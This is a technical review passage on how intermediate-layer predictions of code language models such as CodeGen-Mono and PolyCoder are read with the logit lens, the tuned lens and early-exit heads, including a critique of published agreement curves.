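# Layer-wise emergence of final predictions in code language models

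## How a prediction is read from a middle layer

A code language model is a neural network that takes source code and returns a probability for each possible next token. It processes the code through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different weights. Normally, the model's final step converts only the last layer's output vector into probabilities. The vectors between layers have the same length, so a researcher can apply that step to any of them and get a next-token prediction from a middle layer. Comparing these predictions with the final one shows at which layer the final answer first appears and whether it stays the same in later layers.

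Engineers compare a middle layer's prediction with the final one to save computation. If layer 10 of 32 already yields the final token, a program could emit it there and skip the other 22 layers, a technique called early exit. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to find the layers where the prediction forms. Both kinds of experiment have been run on several code models, including CodeGen, PolyCoder and CodeLlama. Their results are hard to compare without knowing how each experiment read the middle layers and what it counted as a match.

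### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A token is a short string from a fixed vocabulary, such as a keyword, a bracket, a variable name or part of one. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. *CodeGen* (2022), which introduced the code models of that name, extends this vocabulary with tokens for runs of tabs and spaces. With these tokens, the model doesn't have to predict a dozen spaces one by one at the start of a deeply indented line.

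Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=P(t_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}P(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i)$$

Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the real next token. The top token at a position is the one with the highest probability.

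The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers. In the CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters, $d$ is 2,560 and the vector then passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer, and each sublayer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything that the earlier layers have added.

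Attention moves information between positions. At position $i$ an attention head computes a weight for every position up to and including $i$, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and sums the results in proportion to the weights. Suppose a Python file defines `items` and opens a loop over it forty lines later. Attention is then the only route by which the earlier name can affect the prediction after `in`, because the feed-forward sublayer works on one position at a time. That sublayer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, slightly simplified, layer $l$ does this:

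$$m^l = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x^{l-1}), \qquad x^l = m^l + \mathrm{FFN}^l(m^l)$$

Here $x^l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, and $\mathrm{FFN}^l(m^l)$ is the feed-forward update. CodeGen departs from this a little. To run faster on its hardware, it computes both sublayers from the same input and adds both results at once:

$$x^l = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(\mathrm{LN}(x^{l-1})) + \mathrm{FFN}^l(\mathrm{LN}(x^{l-1}))$$

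LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard spread. In CodeGen, a feed-forward sublayer cannot use the output of attention in the same layer. That output becomes available one layer later.

After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. The product is one score per token, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order:

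$$p_L = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(x^L)\,W_U)$$

A token that leads at an early layer can be overtaken later, because each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the unembedding columns of two tokens. Leaving normalisation aside, token $a$ outranks token $b$ after layer $l$ when $x^l\cdot(u_a-u_b)$ is positive, and each later sublayer adds a positive or negative amount to that number. A large enough negative amount puts $b$ ahead, and a later positive one can restore $a$. Elhage and colleagues write that information in the stream persists until a layer actively deletes it, and they report hints that certain heads and neurons do this by adding the negative of what earlier layers put there.

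### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's own last step to a middle layer. Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, gives the formula in its compact form, which in the notation above reads

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(x^l)\,W_U)$$

The calculation is the same as for the real output, except that $x^l$ replaces $x^L$. The method comes from an August 2020 blog post by a writer known as nostalgebraist. On GPT-2, it gave distributions that converged more or less steadily on the final answer, but by 2021 nostalgebraist had found that it worked much less well on another model family, GPT-Neo.

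The main attraction of applying the unembedding to a middle layer is that it requires no training, but doing so at every layer takes a lot of computation. For the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen, each application takes about 2,560 × 50,000, or 128 million, multiplications per position. Reading all 31 middle layers therefore takes about 4 billion, more than the model's own forward pass. This hardly matters in a laboratory study, but it matters a good deal in early exit, which is meant to save computation.

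Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) show in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the formula amounts to setting every later layer's update to zero. Zero may be a poor approximation, because if the later layers add much the same vector whatever the input, the model will have come to depend on that vector, and leaving it out distorts every reading in the same direction. The formula also assumes that a middle layer organises information as the last layer does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the unembedding is suited to vectors organised like the last layer's, and that a middle layer may organise the same information differently. An unintelligible reading from layer 5 could therefore mean either that the information is absent there or that it is in another form.

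One can also apply the unembedding to a single feed-forward update instead of the whole residual stream. This gives the tokens that sublayer promotes, not the model's prediction so far.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues repair both weaknesses with one learned affine map per layer, which they call a translator:

$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(A_l x^l + b_l)\,W_U)$$

The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average of the missing updates. The matrix $A_l$ handles the change of format, since, in the words of the *Tuned Lens* documentation, representations "may be rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, so as to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the final distribution, averaged over many positions:

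$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,q_l)=\sum_{v} p_L(v)\,\log\frac{p_L(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Each translator starts as the identity map, so it initially gives the same predictions as the logit lens. Training then changes it as much as needed to fit the data.

Training the translators takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 2<sup>18</sup> tokens, about 66 million tokens, and report that a full set takes under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. Translators can sometimes be reused on a fine-tuned model without retraining. When they applied translators from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, the divergence from the final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna itself. This result may not hold for a code model trained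 heavily on additional source code, which may differ more from its parent than Vicuna does from LLaMA.

A translator is trained to reproduce the model's final distribution and never sees the real next token, so, the paper argues, training does not reward it for learning things the model itself has not learned. But training does reward any match with the final layer that an affine map can produce. If a layer's vectors carried no usable information, the best the translator could do would be to output the average final distribution at every position. It would then agree with the final layer wherever the final top token was the most common one. In source code, with its newlines and brackets, that could be a fair number of positions. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds a pattern of this general sort in ordinary language models, with common tokens dominating the early top predictions under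 the tuned lens and rare tokens dominating them under the logit lens.

### Trained exit heads

An exit head drops the model's unembedding and has a matrix of its own, $V_l$, or a small network in its place:

$$r_l = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(x^l)\,V_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}=-\sum_l \log r_l(t_{i+1})$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises each head for giving a low probability to the actual next token, and sums the penalties over all heads. *Distributed Inference on Mobile Edge and Cloud* (2024) uses a loss of the same form for BERT, a text classifier, with class labels in place of next tokens.

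Heads are much larger than translators. For the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen, a new unembedding has about 128 million weights, while a translator has 6.6 million, so heads on all 31 middle layers would have more weights than the model itself. Belrose and colleagues also observed that a new unembedding needs many more training steps than a translator and often predicts worse. Engineers therefore tend to attach only a few heads. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Self-Supervised Early Exits* (2024) puts four heads on a model of $L$ layers, with head $k$ at layer $\lfloor kL/5\rfloor$, and either starts them from scratch or copies the final head into them. On a 32-layer model, this places them at layers 6, 12, 19 and 25. An experiment with that spacing can show that the final token appeared between layers 12 and 19, but not at which layer.

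Training the heads together with the rest of the network changes the model being measured. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) calls this conventional procedure joint optimization. It changes the middle layers so that they predict well early, so any early agreement with the final prediction is partly a product of the training. *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (2026) describes freezing the network and training only the heads as a common option for large pretrained models, where updating all the layers can require too many resources. Freezing preserves the network's original computation, but a head trained on real next tokens may still extract a prediction that the later layers would never have made.

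*Darkness Visible* (2026) shows how much the choice of readout matters by applying both lenses to the same twelve-layer language model over 204,800 tokens and measuring how often the top token is the real next token. At layer 5, counting from zero, the logit lens is right 8.6% of the time and the tuned lens 16.2%. The gap peaks at 8.2 percentage points at layer 6 and disappears at the last layer, where both lenses reach 39.0%. A claim like "the model has half its final accuracy by layer 7" therefore depends on the readout as well as the model.

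### Agreement and correctness

Let $\hat y_{l,i}$ be the top token at layer $l$ and position $i$, under whichever readout the experiment uses. The agreement rate at layer $l$ is the share of the $N$ positions where this token equals the top token of the last layer:

$$A_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_{l,i}=\hat y_{L,i}\right]$$

The bracket counts one when the tokens match and zero otherwise. Correctness is calculated the same way, but with the token in the real file, or the answer to a set task, in place of $\hat y_{L,i}$. The last layer always agrees with itself, so $A_L$ is 100%, whereas its correctness is the model's accuracy. *When Neural Code Completion Models Size up the Situation* (Sun, 2024) reports that a GPT-2 model for code completion got 14.5% of tokens wrong when using all its layers, so its last-layer correctness is 85.5%. A middle layer scoring 80% would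 therefore be 5.5 percentage points below the last layer on correctness, but 20 points below it on agreement.

Agreement with the final layer and correctness against the source file give the same result when the final layer's top token is correct. When that token is wrong, any middle layer that agrees with it is also wrong, while one that disagrees may be right. Correctness can also count a reasonable prediction as wrong, since a programmer could have written `for item in items` or `for x in items` and the file records only one of them. Agreement doesn't require a reference file, so it can be measured on text the model generated. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) uses agreement as the label for training a small classifier, which takes a middle layer's vector and predicts whether that layer's top token matches the final layer's.

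Agreement is still a coarse measure. If `range` has probability 0.41 at some layer and `len` has 0.40, a tiny update can swap their order and turn agreement into disagreement. If `range` climbs from 0.30 to 0.95 and leads throughout, agreement does not change. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, partly avoids these problems by reporting each layer's KL divergence from the final distribution and the overlap between its top few candidates and those of the last layer.

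### First and stable agreement

For a single position there are two natural answers to the question of when the final token appears. The first agreement layer is the shallowest layer whose top token equals the final one. The stable agreement layer is the shallowest from which the top token equals the final one at every later layer as well:

$$f=\min\{l:\hat y_l=\hat y_L\},\qquad s=\min\{l:\hat y_m=\hat y_L\ \text{for all}\ m\ge l\}$$

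Here $f\le s$, and the difference $s-f$ is a rough measure of refinement, meaning the number of layers over which the prediction keeps changing after the final token first appears.

Here is an invented example. A model with eight layers completes `for i in`, and a readout gives these top tokens:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top token | `the` | `range` | `range` | `len` | `enumerate` | `range` | `range` | `range` |
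| Agrees with layer 8 | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

First agreement is at layer 2 and stable agreement is at layer 6, so the difference is four. If the file actually continues with `items`, correctness is zero at every layer, even though five of the eight layers agree with the final prediction. If it continues with `enumerate` instead, only layer 5 is correct, and it is one of the three layers that disagree with the final prediction.

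Which of the two numbers matters depends on the purpose. For early exit, it is first agreement, because a program that stops at layer 2 emits `range`, as the full model would, and never runs the later layers that predict `len`. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* therefore treats the earliest layer that matches the final prediction as the optimal exit. This gives an upper bound on the savings, because reaching it would require an exit rule that identifies that layer without running the later ones. Real rules use signals such as low entropy, which means that probability is concentrated on few tokens. In the example, a rule that stopped at layer 5 would emit `enumerate` instead of `range`.

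Stable agreement is the better measure of when a prediction has settled. Belrose and colleagues call it prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. The statements "the final token emerges at layer 2" and "the prediction settles at layer 6" can both be true of one model on one input.

### What an average curve hides

Published curves usually show $A_l$, an average over thousands of positions. Between one layer and the next, some positions gain agreement and others lose it, and the curve shows only the difference:

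$$A_{l+1}-A_l=\text{share gained}-\text{share lost}$$

If 40 of 100 positions are in agreement at layer 4 and 50 at layer 5 (these numbers are also invented), ten positions may have gained agreement while none lost it, or all 40 may have lost it while 50 others gained it. Agreement rises by ten percentage points either way, so a curve that climbs at every layer is compatible with many reversals on single tokens.

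The table in *Darkness Visible* gives a real example, for correctness rather than agreement. Under the tuned lens, the share of correct top tokens rises at every one of the twelve layers and ends at 39.0%. In the same table, 53.0% of tokens are not correct at any layer, so 47.0% are correct at one or more layers. For the difference of 8 points, or roughly 16,000 tokens, some earlier layer had the right token on top and the last layer did not, which the curve does not show.

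To expose such reversals, an experimenter can plot two more curves beside $A_l$: the share of positions whose first agreement layer is $l$ or shallower, and the share whose stable agreement layer is $l$ or shallower. These are upper and lower bounds on $A_l$, respectively. All three curves coincide if no position ever loses agreement, and a wider spread means that more positions lose agreement and later regain it.

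A fall in the average is more informative than a rise. If $A_l$ drops by six points at the next layer, the share of positions lost exceeds the share gained by six points, so at least 6% of positions had the final token on top at layer $l$ and something else at layer $l+1$. The final token must return to the top at all of these positions by layer $L$, where agreement is complete by definition. This holds under any readout, but it doesn't establish whether the model's computation moved away from the token. *PatchLens* (2026) makes the general point that the logit lens shows information present in an activation, which need not be what the model uses. A layer could produce the same six-point drop just by re-encoding its information in a form less compatible with the unembedding.

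## Agreement curves in CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder

Haider and colleagues (2024) measured agreement at every layer of CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder. In both models, it falls at some depth and then climbs steeply towards the last layers. The curves come from a larger study of the feed-forward sublayers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical model of this kind. The researchers wanted to know what patterns in source code these sublayers respond to, whether editing the weights can remove a chosen pattern, and how the layers build the final output.

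### Models and test examples

CodeGen-Mono, from Salesforce Research, was trained only on Python in its last stage of training. PolyCoder, from Carnegie Mellon University, was trained on code in twelve languages. Both have 2.7 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Haider and colleagues ran CodeGen-Mono on Python files from GitHub, and PolyCoder on Python, Go and Java files.

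The test examples come from single lines of code. A line of $n$ tokens gives $n$ examples, one for each prefix. For instance, if the tokenizer splits `total = sum(values)` into `total`, `=`, `sum`, `(`, `values` and `)`, the first example is `total`, the second is `total =`, and the sixth is the whole line. For each example, the experiment reads a top token from every layer and compares it with the model's final one. It doesn't use the real next token in the file, so the results measure agreement, not correctness.

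PolyCoder may have seen some of these test files in training. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) describe building its training set from GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars, and Haider and colleagues applied the same threshold to their test files. If predictions for memorised lines settle at a different depth from those for new lines, the curves mix the two.

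### The four curves

Haider and colleagues number the layers from 1 to 32 and describe the curves as follows.

| Model and language | Lower layers | Middle layers | Upper layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen-Mono, Python | No agreement up to layer 15 | Some at layer 16, then a drop until layer 20 | Slow rise to layer 28 or 29, then a steep one to layer 31 |
| PolyCoder, Python | A little, up to layer 5 | A fall, but not to zero | Slow rise after layer 20, steep after 25 |
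| PolyCoder, Go | A little, up to layer 7 | A fall, but not to zero | Slow rise after layer 20, steep after 25 |
| PolyCoder, Java | Some in the first layers | A fall until layer 20 | Slow rise after layer 20, steep over the last four layers |

Haider and colleagues plot agreement frequencies, but their description gives no percentages, so it supports claims about where agreement rises and falls, but not about how much. PolyCoder's early peak could be one example in fifty or one in ten. The paper calls the late rise exponential but doesn't report fitting a curve to it, and the description only supports calling it steep. Under exponential growth, agreement would multiply by the same factor at each layer, which can't continue for long because agreement can't exceed 100%.

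The "no agreement" in CodeGen-Mono's first fifteen layers probably means too little agreement to see on the plot. When Haider and colleagues split the examples by length, they found some agreement in the model's first layer for short prefixes. Both can be true if those examples make up a tiny share of the total.

The three PolyCoder curves are similar even though Python, Go and Java differ much in syntax, so the early peak is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of Python. Because the curves are averages, they don't show whether the examples that agree at layer 5 also agree at layer 25.

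### Residual stream or feed-forward update

What the curves mean depends on which vector Haider and colleagues multiplied by the unembedding. They took their method from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who treat a feed-forward sublayer as a kind of lookup table. The rows of its first matrix are keys $k_i$ and the rows of its second are values $v_i$. Leaving out a constant term, the sublayer computes

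$$y^l=\sum_i c_i\,v_i,\qquad c_i=\max(0,\;x\cdot k_i)$$

where $x$ is the normalised residual stream at that point. A key whose dot product with $x$ is large has found its pattern in the input, and the sublayer adds the matching value vector in proportion. The sum $y^l$ is the feed-forward update. In each of the two code models, a layer has 10,240 such pairs, which makes 327,680 over 32 layers.

Haider and colleagues do not make clear whether they apply the unembedding to a single value vector, the whole update or the residual stream. They write that they apply it to "each value vector", which they describe as the output of the second feed-forward matrix. Geva and colleagues use "value vector" to mean a row of weights that is the same for every input. Haider and colleagues can hardly have used a fixed row, because they get one top token per layer for each input. Their formula makes most sense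 if the vector is the whole update, $y^l$, but their introduction refers to the output of the layer, which would normally mean the residual stream.

An invented example with two tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows how much the two readings can differ. Let the unembedding column of token A be $(1,0)$ and that of B be $(0,1)$. The stream is $(3,0)$ before the feed-forward sublayer, and the update is $(0,1)$.

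| Vector | Value | Score of A | Score of B | Top token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stream before the update | $(3,0)$ | 3 | 0 | A |
| Update | $(0,1)$ | 0 | 1 | B |
| Stream after the update | $(3,1)$ | 3 | 1 | A |

If the model's final token is A, the top token read from the stream matches it both before and after this sublayer, but the top token read from the update does not. An experimenter who reads only updates could therefore find zero agreement at every layer, even if A is the stream's top token from the first layer to the last.

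Adding an update to the stream can also produce a top token that neither vector had. Suppose a token C has the column $(0.8,0.8)$ and the update is $(0,3)$. The stream $(3,0)$ gives A a score of 3 and C a score of 2.4, and the update gives B 3 and C 2.4. Their sum, $(3,3)$, gives A and B 3 each and C 4.8, so C ranks first, though it ranked second in both.

Geva and colleagues measured how often such cases occur in a 16-layer, 247-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 4,000 prefixes and examined both the stream and the updates. In the stream, the model's final prediction already ranked first in the bottom few layers for roughly a third of the prefixes, and this share grew rapidly from layer 10.

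In the vast majority of examples, adding the update left the stream's top token unchanged, even though in most of these the update's own top token was different. When the stream's top token did change, it rarely changed to the update's top token and more often changed to a third token, as with C above. Geva and colleagues conjecture that the sublayer may work as a veto, lowering the leading token's score so that another strong candidate passes it.

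They also examined by hand 100 cases in which the last layer's update produced such a third token. The new top token was unrelated in meaning to the old one in 66 cases and related in 34, as when "later" became "earlier". So the last update can still change the prediction, even though the update's own top token is usually a poor predictor of the new one.

Earlier results on feed-forward layers might lead one to expect CodeGen-Mono's long stretch of near-zero agreement. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to individual value vectors and compared each vector's top token with the token that followed the training text that most strongly activated its key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate climbed to 3.5%, compared with about 0.0004% for a random guess from a vocabulary of some 270,000 tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers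 may not use the same vector space as the output.

The resemblance is suggestive, but it doesn't establish which vector Haider and colleagues read. They made a different comparison, and reading the residual stream can also give poor results, as the logit lens did on GPT-Neo.

The value at layer 32 would help show whether the curve is for the stream or the updates, because a curve for the stream must end at 100%, while one for the updates can end lower. Haider and colleagues say CodeGen-Mono's curve rises steeply until the second-last layer, which could mean that agreement drops at layer 32 or that they left that layer out.

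Their notation raises another doubt. They write the model's final output as $o^L$, the top token of layer $L$, and define every layer's top token by the same formula. Taken literally, this compares every update with the last update rather than with the model's prediction. This is probably a slip, since Geva and colleagues use the same symbol for the stream after the last layer, but only the code could confirm it.

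The formula also omits the logit lens's normalisation step, which multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight. Even if Haider and colleagues did read the residual stream, their readout wasn't quite the logit lens, and the omission can change which token ranks first.

If the curves track updates, which is the more likely reading, the dips are much less interesting. Suppose the final token ranks first in the update at layer 16 but not in the update at layer 18. It may still have ranked first in the stream throughout, as A did in the example. Agreement would then be non-monotonic in what the sublayers add, but the prediction itself would not have reversed. An engineer also couldn't use the curves to estimate how much computation early exit would save, because a program that stops at layer 16 outputs the top token in the stream, not in the update.

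### Short and long prefixes

Haider and colleagues repeated the measurement for each context length (the number of tokens in the prefix) and plotted the results as heatmaps of layer against length. For CodeGen-Mono, the lengths run from 1 to 89 tokens. For PolyCoder, they run to 184 on Python and Go, and to 188 on Java.

With the shortest prefixes, some examples agree in the first layer in all four settings. As the prefixes get longer, agreement shifts to the upper layers (above layer 18 in CodeGen-Mono). PolyCoder has an extra band of agreement around layers 4 to 6 at every context length, so short prefixes can't fully explain its early peak. If early layers tend to favour very common tokens, that could also produce such a band.

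Haider and colleagues explain the main trend by differences in what the layers respond to. A short prefix may only require completing a keyword or a familiar sequence of tokens, which the lower layers can do. A longer prefix requires more understanding of the code, which they attribute to the upper layers.

Their evidence for this comes from the keys. For each key, they collected the 50 prefixes that activated it most. They then used search patterns to find keys connected with a chosen programming library or concept, and read 15 to 25 keys per layer by hand. In CodeGen-Mono, one key in layer 1 responds to the word `frame` and one in layer 7 to `assert`. A key in layer 26 responds to image handling in several forms, and one in layer 32 responds to machine learning loss functions, including one written as an equation without the word "loss".

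The division between lower and upper layers is not strict, since one PolyCoder key in layer 8 already responds to Java error handling in general, whether the code logs the error, prints it or checks for it. The search patterns may also have been too broad. For the numerical library NumPy, the printed pattern is `np.`, in which an unescaped dot matches any character, so `input` would count as a hit. The pattern selected 114,020 keys, about a third of the total. The broad trend matches what Geva and colleagues found in English. Their annotators saw mostly surface patterns, such as a shared last word, in layers 1 to 9, and more shared topics in layers 10 to 16.

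The heatmaps compare short and long prefixes, but they can't separate the effect of context length from that of position in the line. Every prefix starts at the beginning of a line, so a prefix of three tokens always ends at the line's third token.

In the extreme case, the prefix is one token, so attention has only one position to use and the model's output depends on that token alone. Every line that starts with `self` gives the same final prediction, very likely a dot. A model needs little more than a table of which token usually follows each token, so the first layer could plausibly match the final prediction sometimes. This would be true even if longer contexts didn't make any of the other predictions harder.

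The mix of lines also changes as prefixes get longer. Only a line with at least 80 tokens can supply an 80-token prefix, and such lines are unusual in most code. They might be lists of constants, long strings or chains of function calls. If agreement shifts to later layers at the long end of a heatmap, the shift could reflect the fact that the examples there come from fewer lines and a different kind of line.

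Even the longest prefixes are short for these models. At 188 tokens, they fill about 9% of PolyCoder's 2,048-token window. If the inputs were single lines, as the description suggests, they also left out the earlier lines where a programmer would have defined the variables. The heatmaps are therefore weak evidence of how agreement behaves in the middle of a real file, where the next token may depend on a function forty lines up.

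Geva and colleagues report a related effect of short prefixes. In at least 68% of their examples, the update's top token differed from the top token of every value vector in that layer. When at least one value vector did match, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. They suggest that single value vectors may store very common patterns directly, which fits the idea that the start of a line is often a simple lookup. But they don't give the share of common words and short prefixes in the whole sample, so it isn't clear how much higher the shares are among the matching examples.

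An experimenter could separate length from position by fixing the position and varying how much text comes before it. For example, they could take the point after `np.` in the middle of a file and give the model the last 2, 10, 50 and 200 tokens, continuing across line breaks. Extra context will sometimes change the final prediction, so the fairest comparison would use only the positions where it stays the same. If agreement still came later with more context, Haider and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

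### Early layers as "thinking" layers

Haider and colleagues call the early layers "thinking" layers because they rarely agree with the output. In their view, these layers mainly process the input and do not directly affect the output, while the later layers are crucial for predicting the next token.

Low agreement doesn't establish this. Every update goes into the final residual stream, and one from layer 3 is added in the same way as one from layer 30. An early update can add a lot to the final token's score even if it adds more to another token's. In the two-token example, updates of $(2,1.9)$ and $(2,2.1)$ both raise A's score by 2, but only the first agrees with A.

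This doesn't prove that the early layers of CodeGen-Mono have a large direct effect. Their contributions may be small, or later layers may cancel them, as Elhage and colleagues suggest some heads and neurons do. To find out, someone would have to compute the contributions, or remove the early updates and see how the output changes. Removing them would also measure the indirect effect, since later layers take the early updates as input. A model without its first fifteen layers would almost certainly predict badly, so those layers are crucial in that sense too.

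Haider and colleagues ran an experiment of the second kind, though for another purpose. They picked a programming library, found the keys whose 50 strongest prefixes included it, and set those keys to zero. They then tested next-token accuracy on 10,000 lines that used the library and 10,000 that didn't. Accuracy fell notably on the first group and changed little on the second. This is better evidence about what the sublayers do than any agreement curve, because they changed the computation and measured the result. But they zeroed the selected keys in all 32 layers at once, so the results don't show which layers mattered. Zeroing the same keys only in layers 1 to 15, and then only in layers 16 to 32, would have tested the "thinking" interpretation quite directly.

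Other findings also fit the label poorly. PolyCoder's small peak is in exactly the layers that are supposed to have no direct impact. For some short prefixes, both models' predictions at layer 1 match their final output. In Geva and colleagues' English model, the final token ranked first in the stream in the bottom few layers for a third of the prefixes, which could not have been inferred from the updates.

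If the formula describes what the experiment did, the results support the narrower claim that applying the unembedding to updates from the lower half of CodeGen-Mono almost never yields the final token. The tuned lens can help show whether the information is missing from those updates or only encoded in another form, but the experiments that use it on smaller PolyCoder and CodeGen models apply it to the residual stream rather than to individual updates.

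### One language or twelve

PolyCoder's agreement curve has an early peak, and CodeGen-Mono's doesn't. Haider and colleagues believe this is because PolyCoder's training was multilingual and CodeGen-Mono's was monolingual, but they don't test this explanation.

The label "monolingual" is somewhat misleading, because CodeGen-Mono was trained on code in six languages before it was trained on Python alone. *CodeGen* explains that Salesforce trained the family in three stages, each later stage starting from the weights of the previous one. The first stage used the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of mostly English text, 7.6% of it from GitHub. The second used C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python, and produced CodeGen-Multi. The third used only Python and produced CodeGen-Mono.

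PolyCoder differs from CodeGen-Mono in much more than the number of programming languages. Xu and colleagues trained it from random weights on 249 GB of code, so the natural language in its training data was mainly in comments. They also trained a new tokenizer on a sample of that code, whereas CodeGen extends GPT-2's. The order of computation inside a layer also differs. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists parallel sublayers among CodeGen's features, while PolyCoder follows GPT-2, in which attention runs first and the feed-forward sublayer uses its output.

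The two models also differ greatly in coding ability. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) lists pass@1 for both, the percentage of programming problems a model solves in a single attempt.

| | CodeGen-Mono 2.7B | PolyCoder 2.7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights | From CodeGen-Multi | Random |
| Natural language in training | Hundreds of gigabytes, mostly English | Mainly comments in code |
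| Programming languages | Six, then Python alone | Twelve together |
| Tokenizer | GPT-2's, with added whitespace tokens | New, trained on code |
| Attention and feed-forward | In parallel | One after the other |
| Pass@1 | 23.70% | 5.59% |

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* describes these scores as results on the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks combined. But CodeGen-Mono's score is identical to the one *CodeGen* reports for HumanEval alone, so the description may be wrong. The gap between the models is large either way.

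Part of that gap may come from PolyCoder's short training. Xu and colleagues had the budget for only 150,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens, which is less than half of the 320,000 steps in the default configuration. The error on held-out code was still falling when they stopped, and they conclude that more training would have improved the model. An undertrained model may well distribute its computation across layers differently from a fully trained one, regardless of which languages it learned from.

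CodeGen's parallel sublayers could delay agreement by a layer or so, but they hardly explain why it has nothing before layer 16 when PolyCoder has a peak at layer 5. The tokenizers could matter more because they determine what the model has to predict. A tokenizer that splits names into more pieces creates more positions where the next token is easy to guess. The longest Python prefix has 89 tokens for CodeGen-Mono and 184 for PolyCoder, so either the tokenizers split the same lines very differently or the two runs used different lines. Either way, the two Python curves average over different sets of predictions.

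Salesforce's CodeGen-Multi would be a much better comparison. It is also available with 2.7 billion parameters, and it shares its architecture and tokenizer with CodeGen-Mono. If CodeGen-Multi has an early peak and CodeGen-Mono doesn't, something in the Python-only stage removed the peak. If neither has one, training on several languages isn't enough to produce it, and the architecture, the tokenizer and the English pretraining become more likely explanations.

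Even this pair isn't perfectly matched, because CodeGen-Mono has had all of CodeGen-Multi's training plus a further stage on Python. To separate the effect of Python from that of extra training, someone would need to train CodeGen-Multi further on its six languages, for as many tokens as the Python stage used.

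## Keywords, identifiers and dips under the tuned lens

In June 2023, two students at Delft University of Technology used the tuned lens to read the residual stream of smaller PolyCoder and CodeGen models. Their results describe the running prediction, which can't be read from single feed-forward updates. Mekkes (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on User and Language Defined Elements*, compared how early PolyCoder predicts keywords and punctuation with how early it predicts names chosen by programmers. Keeler (2023), in *A Cross-Lingual Evaluation of CodeGen's Performance in Code Completion*, looked for the layers at which CodeGen first predicts a token correctly. Both compared each layer's top token with the actual token in the file, so they measured whether it was correct, not whether it matched the model's final prediction.

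*A Study on the Impact of Common Code Structures on CodeParrot's Autocompletion* (Popescu, 2023) and *Cross-lingual Performance of CodeGPT on the Code Completion Task* (Kuo, 2023) are companion bachelor theses from short projects, finished three months after Belrose and colleagues published the tuned lens. The two students had the same supervisors and covered the same six programming languages, but each studied a different 12-layer model, and their results are the closest thing to a replication.

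Later studies of prediction depth have mostly used ordinary text. For example, *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) applies the logit lens to GPT-2 and finds that the correct token forms roughly in the middle layers and then becomes more probable. No later study seems to have repeated or corrected either Delft experiment on the same model, so it's best to treat their numbers as first estimates.

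### How Mekkes sorted the tokens

The PolyCoder model in this experiment has 400 million parameters and 24 layers. For each of six languages (Java, C++, Python, Go, Kotlin and Julia), Mekkes took 200 samples from The Stack, a public collection of openly licensed code, and removed comments and docstrings. The model predicted 1,000 tokens per sample, or about 200,000 per language. It always had at least 1,024 tokens of context, whereas the longest prefix in the experiments on the larger PolyCoder had 188 tokens.

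Mekkes used each language's official reference to classify keywords (`for`, `return`), operators (`+`, `=`) and syntax elements (`(`, `}`) as language-defined. All other tokens except whitespace, which was excluded, were classified as user-defined. The user-defined group is therefore broader than its name suggests, since it includes library names such as `print` and presumably most numbers and words inside strings, as well as variable and function names.

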